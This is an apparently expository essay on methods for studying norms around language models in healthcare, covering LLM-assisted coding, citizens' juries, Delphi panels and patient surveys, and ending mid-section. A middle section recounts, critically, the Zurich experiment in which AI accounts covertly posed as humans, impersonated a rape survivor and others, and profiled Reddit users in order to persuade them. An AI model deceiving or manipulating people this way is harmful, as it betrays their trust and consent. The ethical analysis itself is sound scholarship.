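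The broadest objection to coding with a model came from 419 qualitative researchers in 32 countries. In their letter, *We reject the use of generative artificial intelligence for reflexive qualitative research* (2025), Jowsey, Braun and colleagues argue that reflexive analysis needs a human researcher because the researcher's own perspective is part of the method. They call AI "inappropriate in all phases" of such analysis (quoted in Times Higher Education, *Qualitative researchers’ AI rejection is based on identity, not reason*). Glessmer (2026) summarises the letter's three grounds: generative AI cannot make meaning, qualitative research should remain a human practice, and the technology harms the environment and the workers who filter out toxic content. Purohit and Heuer used reflexive analysis in their study of people who turn to chatbots for support.

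Several researchers published replies in 2026. Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues, in *Beyond Binary Positions*, warn that rejecting generative AI completely could cut qualitative research off from developments elsewhere. Greenhalgh, in *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, shares the signatories' main concerns but distinguishes analysis led by AI from analysis led by people. Ibrahim, Nelson and Voyer, in *Should Generative AI be Used in Reflexive Qualitative Research?*, point out that generative AI includes many models, some of which researchers can configure themselves.

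The argument about human practice is the hardest to answer. If the finding is the researcher's own interpretation, having a model do the interpreting changes the method, however good the model becomes. But a researcher could still use a model to find a half-remembered passage, so ruling out models in "all phases" is too broad. The argument about harm applies to nearly every use of these models, including drafting replies for a hospital. A small model on a researcher's own computer may use less energy, but somebody may still have had to filter its training data.

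The letter also provides some evidence about norms among researchers. At least 419 people are willing to say publicly that their colleagues ought not to use AI in this way. This doesn't show how common the view is, because nobody knows how many people read the letter and chose not to sign. The letter may still change behaviour, since a doctoral student who sees well-known names on it may expect reviewers to object.

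Researchers who try such tools can have more limited reservations. In *Qualitative Coding Analysis through Open-Source Large Language Models*, Ngo, Nguyen Van and colleagues (2026) tested a coding tool that runs entirely on the user's device. Participants found it easy to use and trusted it to extract surface-level content, but doubted that it grasped nuance. They also remained unsure whether it protected their data, although the data never left the device.

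### A method for 167 interviews

Ronaghi, Aveling and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Large-Scale, Rigorous Qualitative Analysis*, describe how a large health project divided the work between people and models. The project's researchers studied diabetes care at 12 community clinics in the United States. In 2024 they interviewed clinicians, administrators, patient representatives and others, and the 167 transcripts came to about 1.3 million words. They had nine months to use the findings to improve a programme for clinics. They designed their method in four steps:

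1. Do the task by hand on a small sample, and decide which parts researchers must do themselves to get to know the data.
2. Split the task into parts, and choose for each part whether to use a model.
3. Compare results with and without the model on a small sample.
4. Apply the method to all the data, and record how people use the output.

The team had 19 codes for the transcripts, such as "team-based care". When given a whole interview and the definition of a code, GPT-4o gave vague answers and missed relevant passages, so the team wrote 177 narrower questions. For each question, software retrieved passages that seemed relevant, and the model answered from those.

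The team adjusted for two biases in the model's answers. If a question contained examples, the model stuck too closely to them, so the team asked the question again without the examples. The model also emphasised what clinics did well, so the team paired each question with one about barriers. The model had to support every statement with a quotation, and a script checked that the quotation appeared in the transcript.

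Ronaghi and colleagues accepted the method if results with and without the model differed about as much as they would expect two researchers to differ. They used this standard instead of kappa because two good researchers can reasonably interpret an interview differently. They compared the method with manual coding of six interviews for four codes and judged that it passed.

This standard is sensible, but the team assumed how much researchers differ and did not measure it. The kind of difference also matters. On relationships between patients and staff, the human analysis emphasised how people treated each other, while the model's analysis emphasised structures and processes. Researchers' slants may partly cancel out in a large team, but a model can repeat the same slant in all 167 interviews. In a study of norms, a model with this slant could overlook remarks about what a nurse owes a patient.

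The model also tended to generalize one interviewee's remark to the whole clinic. When a clinic's interviews barely covered a topic, the model returned loosely related passages, whereas a researcher noted why the topic was missing. The researchers therefore often went back to the transcripts and made the final interpretation themselves.

The team estimates that one person would have needed 93 working weeks to code everything by hand. This is probably too high, because the team assumed that applying 19 codes to a transcript takes almost five times as long as applying four. The article also gives no total for the time people spent on the model's output, which contained about 30 statements for each code at each clinic, or nearly 7,000 altogether. When the team measured the time saved on a smaller task, writing summaries that compared the clinics, using the model's output saved one researcher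 30% of the time and another 55%.

The team used a secure university system to protect the transcripts and published its code and its instructions to the model. All interviewees consented to the study, but the article does not state whether anyone told them that a language model would process their words. Other teams should add a sentence about this to the consent form.

### Checking a model's codes

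Researchers who report agreement between people and a model should explain how they measured it. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used a Llama model to label comments from the r/changemyview experiment and had two people check about 400 labels. Agreement (kappa) was 0.90 between the model and one person and 0.92 with the other, but 0.84 between the two people.

These scores are less reassuring than they look. The two people judged labels that the model had already assigned, which makes agreement more likely than if they had coded the comments from scratch. Going by the published figures, one rejected 21 labels and the other 16, but only two labels were rejected by both. Jaidka and Ahmed had also used the same sample to improve the model's instructions, so, as they acknowledge, the accuracy figures are an upper bound. A better check is to have people code a fresh sample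 before they see the model's labels.

### Models as interviewers

Researchers can also use a language model to interview participants. Participants can agree to this or refuse, as long as researchers tell them beforehand. In a study about norms for language models, people may be reluctant to criticise the technology used to interview them. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning some participants to a human interviewer and comparing the answers.

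Having a model play the interviewee while a researcher practises is less contentious, because nobody mistakes the answers for data. *Inspectable LLM-Simulated Participants for Qualitative Interview Rehearsal* (2026) is about this use.

### The experiment on r/changemyview

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used AI accounts to argue with members of r/changemyview, where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 1,783 comments, but the archive that moderators later released contains 1,532.

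To tailor the replies to each user, the researchers had a separate model guess the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts. In their instructions to this model, they falsely stated that the users had given informed consent. Some accounts posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

The researchers first contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told members on 26 April. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the researchers' explanation, in which they admitted breaking the forum's rule on AI-generated comments and apologised, but argued that the study was necessary because the topic was so important to society. They wrote that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible.

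They also wrote that they had read every comment to make sure it was harmless. A magazine report in the AI Incident Database quotes their later claim that "none of the comments advocate for harmful positions". But according to The Decoder, one account had argued that people born with severe disabilities should be killed.

The experiment broke at least two written rules. The forum forbids undisclosed AI content and bots, and Reddit forbids misleading impersonation. A moderator told Retraction Watch that the forum gladly helps researchers, especially those who ask first, and listed earlier studies it had taken part in. The moderator objected that the Zurich team had not asked and had manipulated members instead of observing them. *NLP Meets the World* (2025), a paper by language-technology researchers, describes the case as a mismatch between the researchers' expectations and those of the people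 they studied.

The moderators filed a complaint and asked the university to block publication. The university replied that the project "yields important insights" and that risks such as trauma were minimal, so suppressing the results would be disproportionate. It had given the lead researcher a formal warning.

Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) reports that an ethics committee reviewed the plan in April 2024 and called it "exceptionally challenging". The committee advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. Complying with the rules would have required disclosing the AI, which the researchers believed would ruin the study. The committee had in effect advised against the design, but its advice was not binding. The moderators also complained that the researchers later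 started tailoring arguments to individual users without a new ethics review.

Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands. The university promised stricter reviews and said its committee would coordinate with online communities before such experiments.

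The researchers then decided not to publish their results. By then the draft had circulated, Retraction Watch had saved a copy, and news sites had reported the main figures.

### Harm to a community

Jaidka and Ahmed report that community members objected because the researchers had not obtained consent, had broken the forum's norm against hidden automation, had invented identities, and had profiled people without permission. Members also asked how the researchers could know that the accounts replying to them were run by people rather than other bots. If they could not, the experiment may not have measured what it was supposed to.

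Most of these objections concern the forum as well as individuals. The 1,532 archived comments appeared in 1,515 threads. The forum had 3.8 million members (Ho, 2025), so even if a different person started each thread, these people would make up only about one in 2,500 members. But once the experiment became public, every member had a reason to wonder whether they were arguing with a person. The researcher Sara Gilbert asked whether the forum could still serve its purpose if people stopped trusting that they were talking to humans. This harm is likely but unproven, because the reports contain no measurements of trust before and after the experiment.

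Individual consent would not have prevented the harm. Even if all 1,515 people had signed a consent form, other readers would still have seen invented testimony presented as a rape survivor's. In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025), the Coalition for Independent Technology Research also says that the experiment wronged the marginalised groups that the accounts impersonated. Some members of these groups may never have used Reddit.

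Ethics rules tend to focus on individuals. Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies*, list the conditions under which an American ethics board may waive consent:

- The risk to participants is minimal.
- The waiver does not harm their rights or welfare.
- The research would not be practicable without the waiver.
- Participants receive further information afterwards where appropriate.

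These rules did not bind the Zurich team, but even if they had, a board could have applied all four without asking how the study would affect the forum.

Research can distress a community even without an intervention. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* describes a paper based on public posts. Its authors had reported obtaining ethical approval, but they retracted the paper after complaints. The article also cites a 2021 study which found that only 13.9% of the Reddit studies it examined mentioned an ethics board or something similar.

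### Asking a community for consent

Sen and colleagues recommend that researchers who cannot obtain individual consent seek approval from the platform or moderators. They add that consulting a community should not replace individual consent where that is possible, and that it is often hard to tell who can speak for a community. Moderators are a sensible first contact, but they may not share every member's view. When the risk is greater, researchers could ask moderators to hold a vote.

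The Zurich team could have asked the moderators to approve the experiment without revealing which comments came from a model, so its argument that disclosure would have ruined the study does not explain why it didn't ask. The moderators would probably have refused, but the team should still have asked them. A community could also agree in advance to a certain type of hidden experiment, with a limit on its length and a ban on false identities. This would resemble the *broad consent* that Sen and colleagues discuss, in which people agree to a range of studies without learning the details of each one.

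Researchers can sometimes study covert influence with individual consent too. Participants in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) consented beforehand to the possibility of encountering persuasive information. The researchers also set up alerts so they could respond to unsafe conversations. Such a study cannot fully replace an experiment on a forum, because people who expect persuasion may react differently from people who think they are talking to another member.

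Some researchers still consider consent impractical. *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026) reports a Reddit experiment in which automated accounts, some presented as human, gave users awards. The team did not obtain consent because it wanted realistic conditions. It planned to inform users through one public post when the study was published, arguing that they would not remember the award. An award is much less intrusive than a made-up story about rape, but many of the users affected will probably never see the post.

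### What a simulated respondent cannot do

Simulating participants with language models avoids deceiving anyone, and Sen and colleagues suggest it for experiments that could harm people. Shen and colleagues note that models have reproduced the results of some surveys and social science studies, but that the models' biases may misrepresent certain groups. They call for continuous checks and direct contact with the people concerned.

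Researchers need to run such checks separately for each group. Suppose 80% of a hospital's patients are under 65. Of these younger patients, 60% accept drafted replies without disclosure, compared with 30% of older patients. Overall acceptance is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 30% = 54%. A model that predicts 54% for both groups gets the overall rate right but overestimates acceptance among older patients by 24 percentage points.

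| Patients | Real acceptance | Simulated acceptance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 60% | 54% | −6 points |
| 65 and over | 30% | 54% | +24 points |
| All | 54% | 54% | 0 |

The hospital has to survey real older patients to discover the error. A random sample of 100 would have a margin of error of about nine points, small enough to reveal a 24-point gap. Generating 10,000 simulated answers would not help, because they would only give a more precise estimate of what the model predicts. Matching group averages is also easier than predicting individuals, and the models that Flemings and Annavaram tested predicted individuals poorly.

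Even an accurate simulation may be out of date, because a model learns from text written before its training ended and norms for using language models can change within months. For example, a model trained before r/CryptoCurrency voted for its ban could have reproduced a norm that the community had since abandoned.

Better models may reduce these errors, but they cannot consent on anyone's behalf. Even if a model correctly predicts that 90% of patients would let a hospital analyse their messages, the hospital does not have their permission, because it has not asked them or given them a chance to set conditions or refuse. The hospital can use simulated patients to find confusing questions in a draft survey, but it has to ask real patients the final questions.

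## Having citizens and experts deliberate

Surveys record what people think when they answer, even if they have barely heard of the tool. In a deliberation, people learn about a subject and debate it before researchers record their conclusions. The two methods can give very different results. *A Critical Assessment of the Two Previous Public Deliberation Workshops* (Lee, 2026) describes a one-day workshop where 30 South Koreans considered whether hospital stays should be free for children. Opposition rose from 23% at the start to 63% at the end. About half were already opposed after the morning's lectures, so most of the change happened before the participants debated.

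Deliberation therefore suggests what patients would want if they knew more. This helps a hospital that needs a rule it can justify, but it is less useful for predicting how patients will react to a line about a language model, because most of them will not have attended any lectures. The philosopher Cristina Lafont, whom Lee cites, objects that participants' views come to resemble those of experts and no longer reflect the public's.

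### A citizens' jury, step by step

A citizens' jury usually consists of 25 to 35 randomly selected people who study a question and make recommendations. *How should artificial intelligence be used in Australian health care?* (Carter, Aquino and colleagues, 2024) reports on a national jury that considered diagnostic AI, not language models, over 18 days in March and April 2023.

Organisers first need a question. The Australian jurors had to say under what circumstances, if any, health systems should use AI to detect or diagnose disease. The words "if any" let them reject such use altogether. The organisers' web page, the University of Wollongong's *National Australian Citizens’ Jury on Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Healthcare*, introduced the question less neutrally, mentioning that AI can help health workers find disease but not that it can miss disease.

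To select the jurors, a recruitment agency posted invitations to 6,000 randomly chosen households. Only 109 eligible people responded (1.8%). From these, an algorithm drew a group that roughly matched the population by gender, age, ancestry, education and place of residence, and 30 people took part. Each received 1,015 Australian dollars, and the organisers covered travel and lent out computers. The agency excluded anyone who worked in a clinical job or on AI. Excluding these professionals prevents them from dominating the discussion, but it means a jury cannot replace interviews with doctors and nurses. Eleven jurors (37%) had a university degree, compared with about 26% of the population. Carter and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer may be unusually civic-minded.

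The jurors spent the first 15 days learning at home. They received a booklet with four case studies and watched four short videos on what AI is, how doctors diagnose disease now, and the benefits and risks of AI. The four experts who made the videos also co-authored the study. They checked each other's drafts and answered the jurors' questions.

Then 28 jurors met in Sydney for three days. Facilitators regularly reshuffled the small groups so that people heard different views. Without a facilitator, one person can disrupt a jury's discussion. In *Assessing the Quality of Community Jury Deliberations*, Abukmail, Dennison and colleagues (2025) compared two online juries and one in-person jury in Britain, which discussed cancer screening and reached their verdicts without a facilitator. In the in-person jury, one participant kept interrupting, and the others explained their values less fully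 than the online jurors did. Since there was only one in-person jury, the difference may be due to that participant rather than the format.

Finally, the Australian jurors drafted recommendations in their own words and voted on them. A recommendation needed 24 votes. Fifteen passed, 13 of them unanimously, including these:

- Australia must have a charter for AI in healthcare, managed by an independent body.
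- There must be a guideline on patients' rights.
- Health workers must have training in an AI system before they use it in practice.
- Monitoring and reporting, including of misuse and bad outcomes, must be mandatory.
- An AI system must perform at least as well as current practice before regulators approve it.

The jurors also gave reasons, which are sometimes more specific than their recommendations. For example, their reasons for the guideline on patients' rights include letting patients refuse AI and learn about the alternatives. A hospital could infer a duty to tell patients when it uses AI, because patients cannot refuse something they don't know about. However, the jurors had heard evidence only about screening and diagnosis.

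The votes were nearly unanimous partly because the recommendations were worded generally, and few people would vote against a guideline on patients' rights. Jurors disagreed when a recommendation had more definite consequences. Two were concerned about giving a right to AI in healthcare to people who were neither citizens nor residents. One objected to making diverse training data mandatory, because a specialised dataset might serve a minority group better.

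An Irish jury of 24 people met in late 2024 to discuss AI in healthcare and made 25 recommendations. The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025) reports that the jury called for strong legislation and believed AI "should always work alongside humans".

### Judging a jury's rigour

*Towards Evidence of Rigour in Empirical Deliberative Democratic Methods* (Frost, Aquino and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for judging such juries and tries it on the Australian one. The Citizens' Jury Rigour and Improvement framework (C-JuRI) has 14 criteria, based on guidelines from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Evaluators check 77 items against juror questionnaires, discussion transcripts and the organisers' documents. The table shows the main criteria.

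| Criterion | Why it matters | The Australian jury |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable purpose | Recommendations are of little use if nobody with power considers them | Few policymakers were involved |
| Unbiased framing | The question can steer jurors towards an answer | Jurors found the issue clearly defined, but the questionnaire did not ask about bias |
| Representativeness | Jurors should bring the range of views and experience found in the population | Random invitations and payment, but no money for childcare |
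| Balanced evidence | Jurors depend on what the organisers show them | Jurors generally found the experts credible, but did not know who had chosen the evidence |
| Quality of judgement | A recommendation should rest on reasons | Transcripts show jurors giving reasons and weighing trade-offs |
| Gains in knowledge | Informed views are the point of the exercise | The share who felt knowledgeable about AI rose from 11% to 86% |
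| Equal chance to speak | Otherwise confident people decide for everyone | Three jurors did not think that everyone had an equal chance |
| Free decisions | Organisers and observers should not influence the result | Jurors had the final say over the wording |

Frost and colleagues found evidence that the jury met 67 of the 77 items. Three were unmet, one did not apply, and the other six were questions that the team added to the framework afterwards. The three items were unmet because the organisers did not publish the names of everyone who influenced the design, tell jurors who chose the evidence, or publish those people's conflicts of interest. These are serious omissions for a jury on a commercial technology.

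The total of 67 should not be read as a score, because the evaluators looked only at the one or two pieces of evidence that best illustrated each item. An item could therefore pass even if the opposite often happened. Three of the four evaluators had also helped run the jury. Frost and colleagues suggest having an independent observer in the room, which would help with both problems. The rise in knowledge is based only on the jurors' own ratings, and a short factual test before and after the jury would be better evidence.

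Nearly a third of the jurors felt they had too little time, even though each had spent at least 24 hours on the task. Frost and colleagues suspect that the question was too broad.

### Deliberating for an afternoon in Michigan

A shorter format can reach more people. *Community perspectives on health AI* (Ryan, Sielaff and colleagues, 2026) reports on five online deliberations about healthcare AI in general, held in 2024 with 159 people in Michigan. Participants received a booklet about two weeks beforehand. In each 5.5-hour session, they heard two presentations and split into groups of six to eight with a trained facilitator. Community organisations did most of the recruiting, which brought in people whom researchers often miss. Of the participants, 35% were Black, 21% were Middle Eastern or North African, and 40% had household incomes below $50,000. But 47% worked in healthcare, so the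 group was not typical of patients.

Participants wanted to know when and how their doctors use AI, and who is responsible if it causes harm. They wanted it to assist clinicians, not replace them. One participant was open to AI working on its own on insurance claims but saw liability problems in clinical decisions. Another welcomed AI that shortens waiting times but would want a second and third opinion if a doctor used it for a diagnosis.

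The team surveyed participants before and after each session about their trust, comfort, knowledge and priorities. The article reports only the demographic answers and leaves the rest for separate publication, so it does not show whether or how the sessions changed anyone's views. A hospital that copies this format should publish both sets of answers alongside the themes, so that readers can tell which views participants already held.

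### Should such groups make health policy?

In 2026 several bioethicists questioned how much authority these groups deserve. Eyal (2026) argues in *The Scaleup Costs, Size, and Statistics Challenge to Democratic Deliberation* that proper deliberation is so expensive that groups are small and rare, and that small groups give unreliable estimates of what the whole population would conclude. A French convention on climate policy, for example, cost more than €6 million. In the South Korean workshop, 19 of 30 people ended up opposing free hospital stays for children, but even if they were a perfectly random sample, the national figure could be anywhere from about 46% to 78%.

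Eyal accepts that a small group can roughly reveal an overwhelming consensus. If 28 randomly chosen people all independently agreed, one could be 95% confident that at least about 90% of the population would too. But the Australian jurors had talked for days before they voted, and they came from the 1.8% who answered the invitation.

James Fishkin, who developed Deliberative Polling, points out that online meetings cost less. Eyal answers that organisers still have to provide computers and training, and doubts that people are as open-minded online as in person. In the British cancer juries, online jurors engaged well with each other's views, which is some evidence against that doubt. Other supporters of deliberation note that parliaments do not mirror the population either. Eyal replies that voters can remove politicians who ignore them but cannot remove jurors.

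Another argument for random selection is equality. *How Bioethicists Can Contribute to Democratic Deliberation* (2026) describes random selection as arguably closer than elections to the ideal of mass participation. Eyal objects that an equal chance of being selected is worth little when that chance may be only one in 100,000.

Better measurement would answer part of the statistical objection. *Understanding what citizens think about Antimicrobial Resistance*, a paper on Deliberative Polling in six countries, criticises most citizens' assemblies for not recording participants' attitudes at the start, and notes that juries and assemblies tend to have no control group. A hospital could survey 600 patients, invite a random 30 of them to deliberate, and then survey all 600 again. It would learn whether the 30 started with unusual views, and whether opinions also changed among the patients who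 did not deliberate.

Hutton Ferris and Kniess (2026), in *Should We Use Citizens' Assemblies to Make Health Policy?*, set the statistical problems aside and ask what such groups are for. They examine three justifications:

- **Public reasons.** On Norman Daniels's account, people can accept a decision that disadvantages them if its reasons are public and relevant and they can appeal. A citizens' assembly may bring out more reasons, but most assemblies get little publicity, and experts may do better on technical subjects.
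- **Better decisions.** Outsiders may notice what experts overlook. In an invented example, patients demand limousines to their dialysis appointments, and officials realise that taxis would be cheaper than ambulances. But outsiders can also choose badly. In a public consultation in Oregon in the 1980s, people ranked vasectomies above hip replacements.
- **Democratic legitimacy.** Parliaments cannot decide everything, so officials end up settling moral questions that nobody elected them to settle. A citizens' assembly can make this more democratic.

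Hutton Ferris and Kniess find the third justification the most convincing, but only for medium-sized questions. In their view, parliaments should settle the big questions, and the smallest are not worth the expense. They don't specify where the boundaries lie. Whether a whole health system must tell patients about drafted replies seems to be a medium-sized question, but the wording of the notice is probably too small.

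The question also has to suit lay people. Lee criticises the South Korean workshops for asking participants what percentage of a bill patients should pay, which requires predicting how patients would respond to different charges. Asking which values should come first would have been better. Similarly, a hospital could ask a jury whether patients are entitled to know about the language model, but not what error rate makes a doctor's check unnecessary.

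The statistical objection is a good reason not to treat a jury's vote as the public's decision. Eyal directs it at regional, national and international policy, since a local meeting can include many of the people affected. But it also applies to a single hospital, where 30 patients are still a small sample. The objection matters much less if the hospital uses the jury to find reasons and exceptions, then measures support for them with a survey. Eyal also values this kind of input, but warns that opening lectures correct misconceptions an organiser might want to discover, and that a final vote discards unusual ideas. The hospital should therefore record what jurors think before the first lecture and keep suggestions that only one or two jurors supported. It also has to act on the results. The editorial *Artificial intelligence in health care* argues that the Australian jury's real value depends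 on carrying out its recommendations, with continuing input from the public.

### Asking experts in repeated rounds

The Delphi method collects experts' judgements without a meeting. Panellists rate a list of statements. The organisers then show them the group's ratings, often with the arguments behind them, reword unclear statements and ask for new ratings. Panellists usually stay anonymous, so nobody has to contradict a senior colleague in public and no single person can dominate. But some may move towards the majority just because they have seen how the others rated.

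*Ethical integration of patient-reported outcomes and digital biomarkers in AI healthcare models* used this method between January and March 2025. It concerned AI models that process patients' reports about their own health and measurements from digital devices, not language models specifically. In the first of two rounds, experts rated recommendations drawn from the literature on a five-point scale and could propose their own. In the second, they rated all the original items again, along with the new ones. The final recommendations included only items that reached consensus, meaning that at least 80% of participants rated them 4 or 5.

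Those items can be the most useful for a study of norms because they show where people would resist a rule. *Seeking consensus on dilemmas related to euthanasia in dementia* is a good model, although it is not about AI. Of its 30 panellists, 26 took part in all three rounds, and the panel reached consensus on seven of 11 statements. The study published the arguments for and against each statement, including the four that remained disputed.

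### How the threshold creates a consensus

Researchers have no agreed definition of consensus. *Management of Rhythm and Conduction Disorders in Cardiac Amyloidosis*, a French study on heart disease, required 66.7% agreement. *Assessing Intellectual Disability in Culturally and Linguistically Diverse Adults* required 85%. According to a review cited in *Emergency undocking in robotic surgery*, the median threshold is 75%.

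The table applies these thresholds, and the 80% from the AI study, to an invented panel of 20 experts advising the hospital.

| Statement | Experts who agree | 66.7% | 75% | 80% | 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor must read drafted replies that contain test results | 18 (90%) | Consensus | Consensus | Consensus | Consensus |
| The hospital must tell patients that a model wrote the draft | 16 (80%) | Consensus | Consensus | Consensus | None |
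| A nurse may check drafts about side effects | 15 (75%) | Consensus | Consensus | None | None |
| Patients may opt out of drafted replies | 14 (70%) | Consensus | None | None | None |

The same answers give the hospital four agreed rules or only one, depending on the threshold for agreement. In a panel of 20, each person counts for five percentage points, so one expert's answer could determine whether the panel agrees that nurses may check drafts. Researchers who choose the threshold after seeing the answers can produce the result they prefer. *Study protocol for developing deprescribing clinical practice guidelines*, a plan for guidelines on stopping medicines safely, therefore recommends setting the threshold in advance.

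A consensus can also emerge because panellists drop out. Suppose 22 of 30 experts (73%) agree with a statement. If four of the eight who disagree lose patience and leave, agreement rises to 85% (22 of 26) without anyone changing their mind. Readers should check how many panellists answered in each round, and researchers should publish the number who agreed with each statement so that a hospital can apply its own threshold.

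Even complete agreement in a Delphi panel shows only what its experts think. The method suits questions that require professional knowledge, such as which messages a nurse can check safely, but panel members have no special authority on what patients expect to be told.

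## Comparing norms between groups of people

Patients and clinicians may hold different norms, and so may healthy and very ill patients. To find out, a hospital has to ask them in a way that allows a fair comparison. Comparing percentages from separate studies does not work. *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) cites two earlier German studies in which 53% and 94% of patients had positive attitudes. Since both studies come from the same country, much of the gap probably reflects whom the researchers asked, and how.

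### Is the difference real?

Both groups need to answer the same question at about the same time, and each group has to be large enough. The table shows how many respondents each group needs for an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level.

| True share who agree in each group | Respondents needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 50% and 70% | About 90 |
| 50% and 60% | About 385 |
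| 50% and 55% | About 1,560 |

The right way to check whether an effect differs between groups is an interaction test, which tests the difference between the effects directly. Researchers often make the mistake of testing each group separately and comparing which results are statistically significant. Suppose hiding the language model lowers older patients' ratings by 12 points and younger patients' ratings by 6, each with a standard error of 4. The effect is statistically significant only among older patients, but this doesn't show that only they mind. The two effects differ by 6 points, and the standard error of that difference is √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

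*Listening to Patients' Voices on the Use of AI in Health Care* (Chandrasekaran, Takale and Moustakas, 2025) analysed answers from 6,904 Canadians in late 2023 about AI in general, not language models specifically. Compared with respondents of Asian origin, Black respondents had an odds ratio of 0.78 for comfort with AI research that uses their health data with consent, and 0.71 without consent. Only the second figure was statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that Black respondents are especially sensitive to the use of data without consent. However, the two figures are close, and their confidence intervals (0.59 to 1.02 and 0.54 to 0.94) mostly overlap. The figures for White respondents were similar, at 0.78 and 0.69, so the survey does not show that consent matters more to Black Canadians than to White ones. It does show that consent matters to people in general. Of all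 respondents, 64.7% were comfortable with this research with consent and 47.4% without, even though the data used without consent would not identify them.

Testing many differences makes false findings more likely. If no real differences exist, 20 independent tests at the 5% threshold have a 64% chance of producing at least one significant result. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 20 would have to meet a threshold of 0.25%. This stricter threshold can hide real differences. *Health literacy and attitudes toward clinical AI* (Sönmez, 2026), a survey in Istanbul, used a milder correction for some of its tests. That correction limits the expected share of false findings among the significant ones.

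Finally, the question has to mean the same thing to both groups. The word used to translate "acceptable" might suggest "permitted" in one language and "good enough" in another. To check, researchers can have native speakers translate the question back and ask a few people in each language to explain it in their own words. For a scale with several items, they can also test *measurement invariance*, which means that people with the same underlying view give the same answers whatever their group. They fit one statistical model to all the groups, require the items to work the same way in each, and see whether the fit gets noticeably worse. Sönmez recommends this test for future group comparisons.

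### A survey of patients in 43 countries

In the largest comparison of patients, Busch and colleagues collected questionnaires from 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals between February and November 2023. The questionnaire came in 26 languages and covered medical AI in general, not language models. Overall, 57.6% of respondents had a positive view of AI in medicine.

Women were slightly less positive than men (55.6% against 59.1%), which the team reports as an adjusted odds ratio of 0.84. The odds for each group are the share that is positive divided by the share that is not. They are 1.25 for women and 1.44 for men, a ratio of 0.87. The published figure is a little lower because the statistical model uses all five possible answers and accounts for differences between hospitals. With over 6,000 women and 6,000 men, even this small gap was statistically significant, but 3.5 percentage points give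 a hospital little reason to treat women and men differently. Women and men also weighed the features of a visit similarly in the American rash experiment.

Health made a much larger difference. The adjusted odds ratio for patients in very poor health, compared with those in very good health, was 0.15. That does not mean they were 15% as likely to be positive. It means that their odds of giving a more favourable answer were about 85% lower. The percentages are easier to read:

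| View of AI in medicine | Very poor health (199 patients) | Very good health (2,538 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely negative | 26.6% | 1.3% |
| Rather negative | 29.2% | 5.3% |
| Negative in total | 55.8% | 6.6% |

The size of this gap is uncertain. African hospitals supplied 5% of all patients but 28% of those in very poor health, and 21% of the extremely negative answers. Some people may have ticked the first box in every row. But the odds ratio was higher for patients in better health, reaching 0.71 for those in good health, so the pattern does not depend only on the 199 sickest patients.

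Busch and colleagues suggest that people become more cautious when AI is more likely to affect their own care. They add that depression or bad experiences with healthcare could also explain the result. The survey data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

In the Canadian survey, respondents with more chronic conditions were slightly more comfortable with AI in healthcare. This seems to contradict the result, but both could be right, because Chandrasekaran and colleagues counted conditions and did not measure how ill people felt. Someone with well-controlled diabetes and heart disease has two conditions and may feel fine.

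Age is a poor predictor of attitudes in both surveys. Busch and colleagues report that young, healthy men were the most positive, but found no significant link between age and general attitudes. In the Canadian survey, people aged 65 and over were more comfortable with AI in healthcare than those aged 16 to 24. A hospital should not assume that its older patients are the ones who object.

The survey also can't be used to rank countries, as the team acknowledges. Differences between hospitals accounted for about 22% of the variation in answers, and the average country had fewer than two hospitals in the survey, so a difference between two countries could just be a difference between two hospitals. The team had tested the questionnaire on patients in Berlin, but that can't show that it works equally well in all 26 languages.

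### How a majority can hide the people at risk

Excluding the survey's 199 patients in very poor health would have raised the overall share with a positive view from 57.6% to at most 58.4%. A hospital that looked only at the overall share would conclude that its patients support AI, even if most of its sickest patients did not.

Very ill patients have more at stake than healthy ones. A clumsy drafted reply about a vaccination does a healthy person little harm, but someone with advanced cancer may depend on the patient portal every week, and a wrong sentence about a drug could seriously harm them. Very ill patients also know things that others don't, such as how often a doctor misses something in a long record.

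Patients in very poor health are the hardest to survey. Busch and colleagues included only people who could complete the questionnaire on their own, and recruited about half of them in radiology departments, whose patients tend to be more stable. If 1.5% of a hospital's patients were in very poor health, as in this survey, a random sample of 600 would include about nine of them. The hospital should recruit more, perhaps 100 or 200, and offer to read the questions aloud. It can then give their answers less weight when it calculates the average for all patients, and publish their results separately.

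Groups that differ in their enthusiasm for AI may still agree on the conditions for using it. In the multinational survey, 70.2% of patients preferred an AI whose reasoning people can follow to a more accurate but opaque one, and this preference varied little between groups. A hospital that asked only how positive people feel about AI would miss this agreement.

### Should a medical model answer alike in every language?

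*Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) asked 348 people in Germany, Spain and the United States whether a language model should give the same medical answer in different languages, such as Spanish and English, or adapt it to the culture associated with each language. The respondents were medical professionals, anthropologists and specialists in natural language processing (NLP), the field that develops language models.

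Respondents chose between two positions. One was that the answer should rest only on current scientific knowledge, regardless of language. The other was that language is part of cultural identity, so the answer should refer to medical practices in that language's culture. The table shows how many chose the second position.

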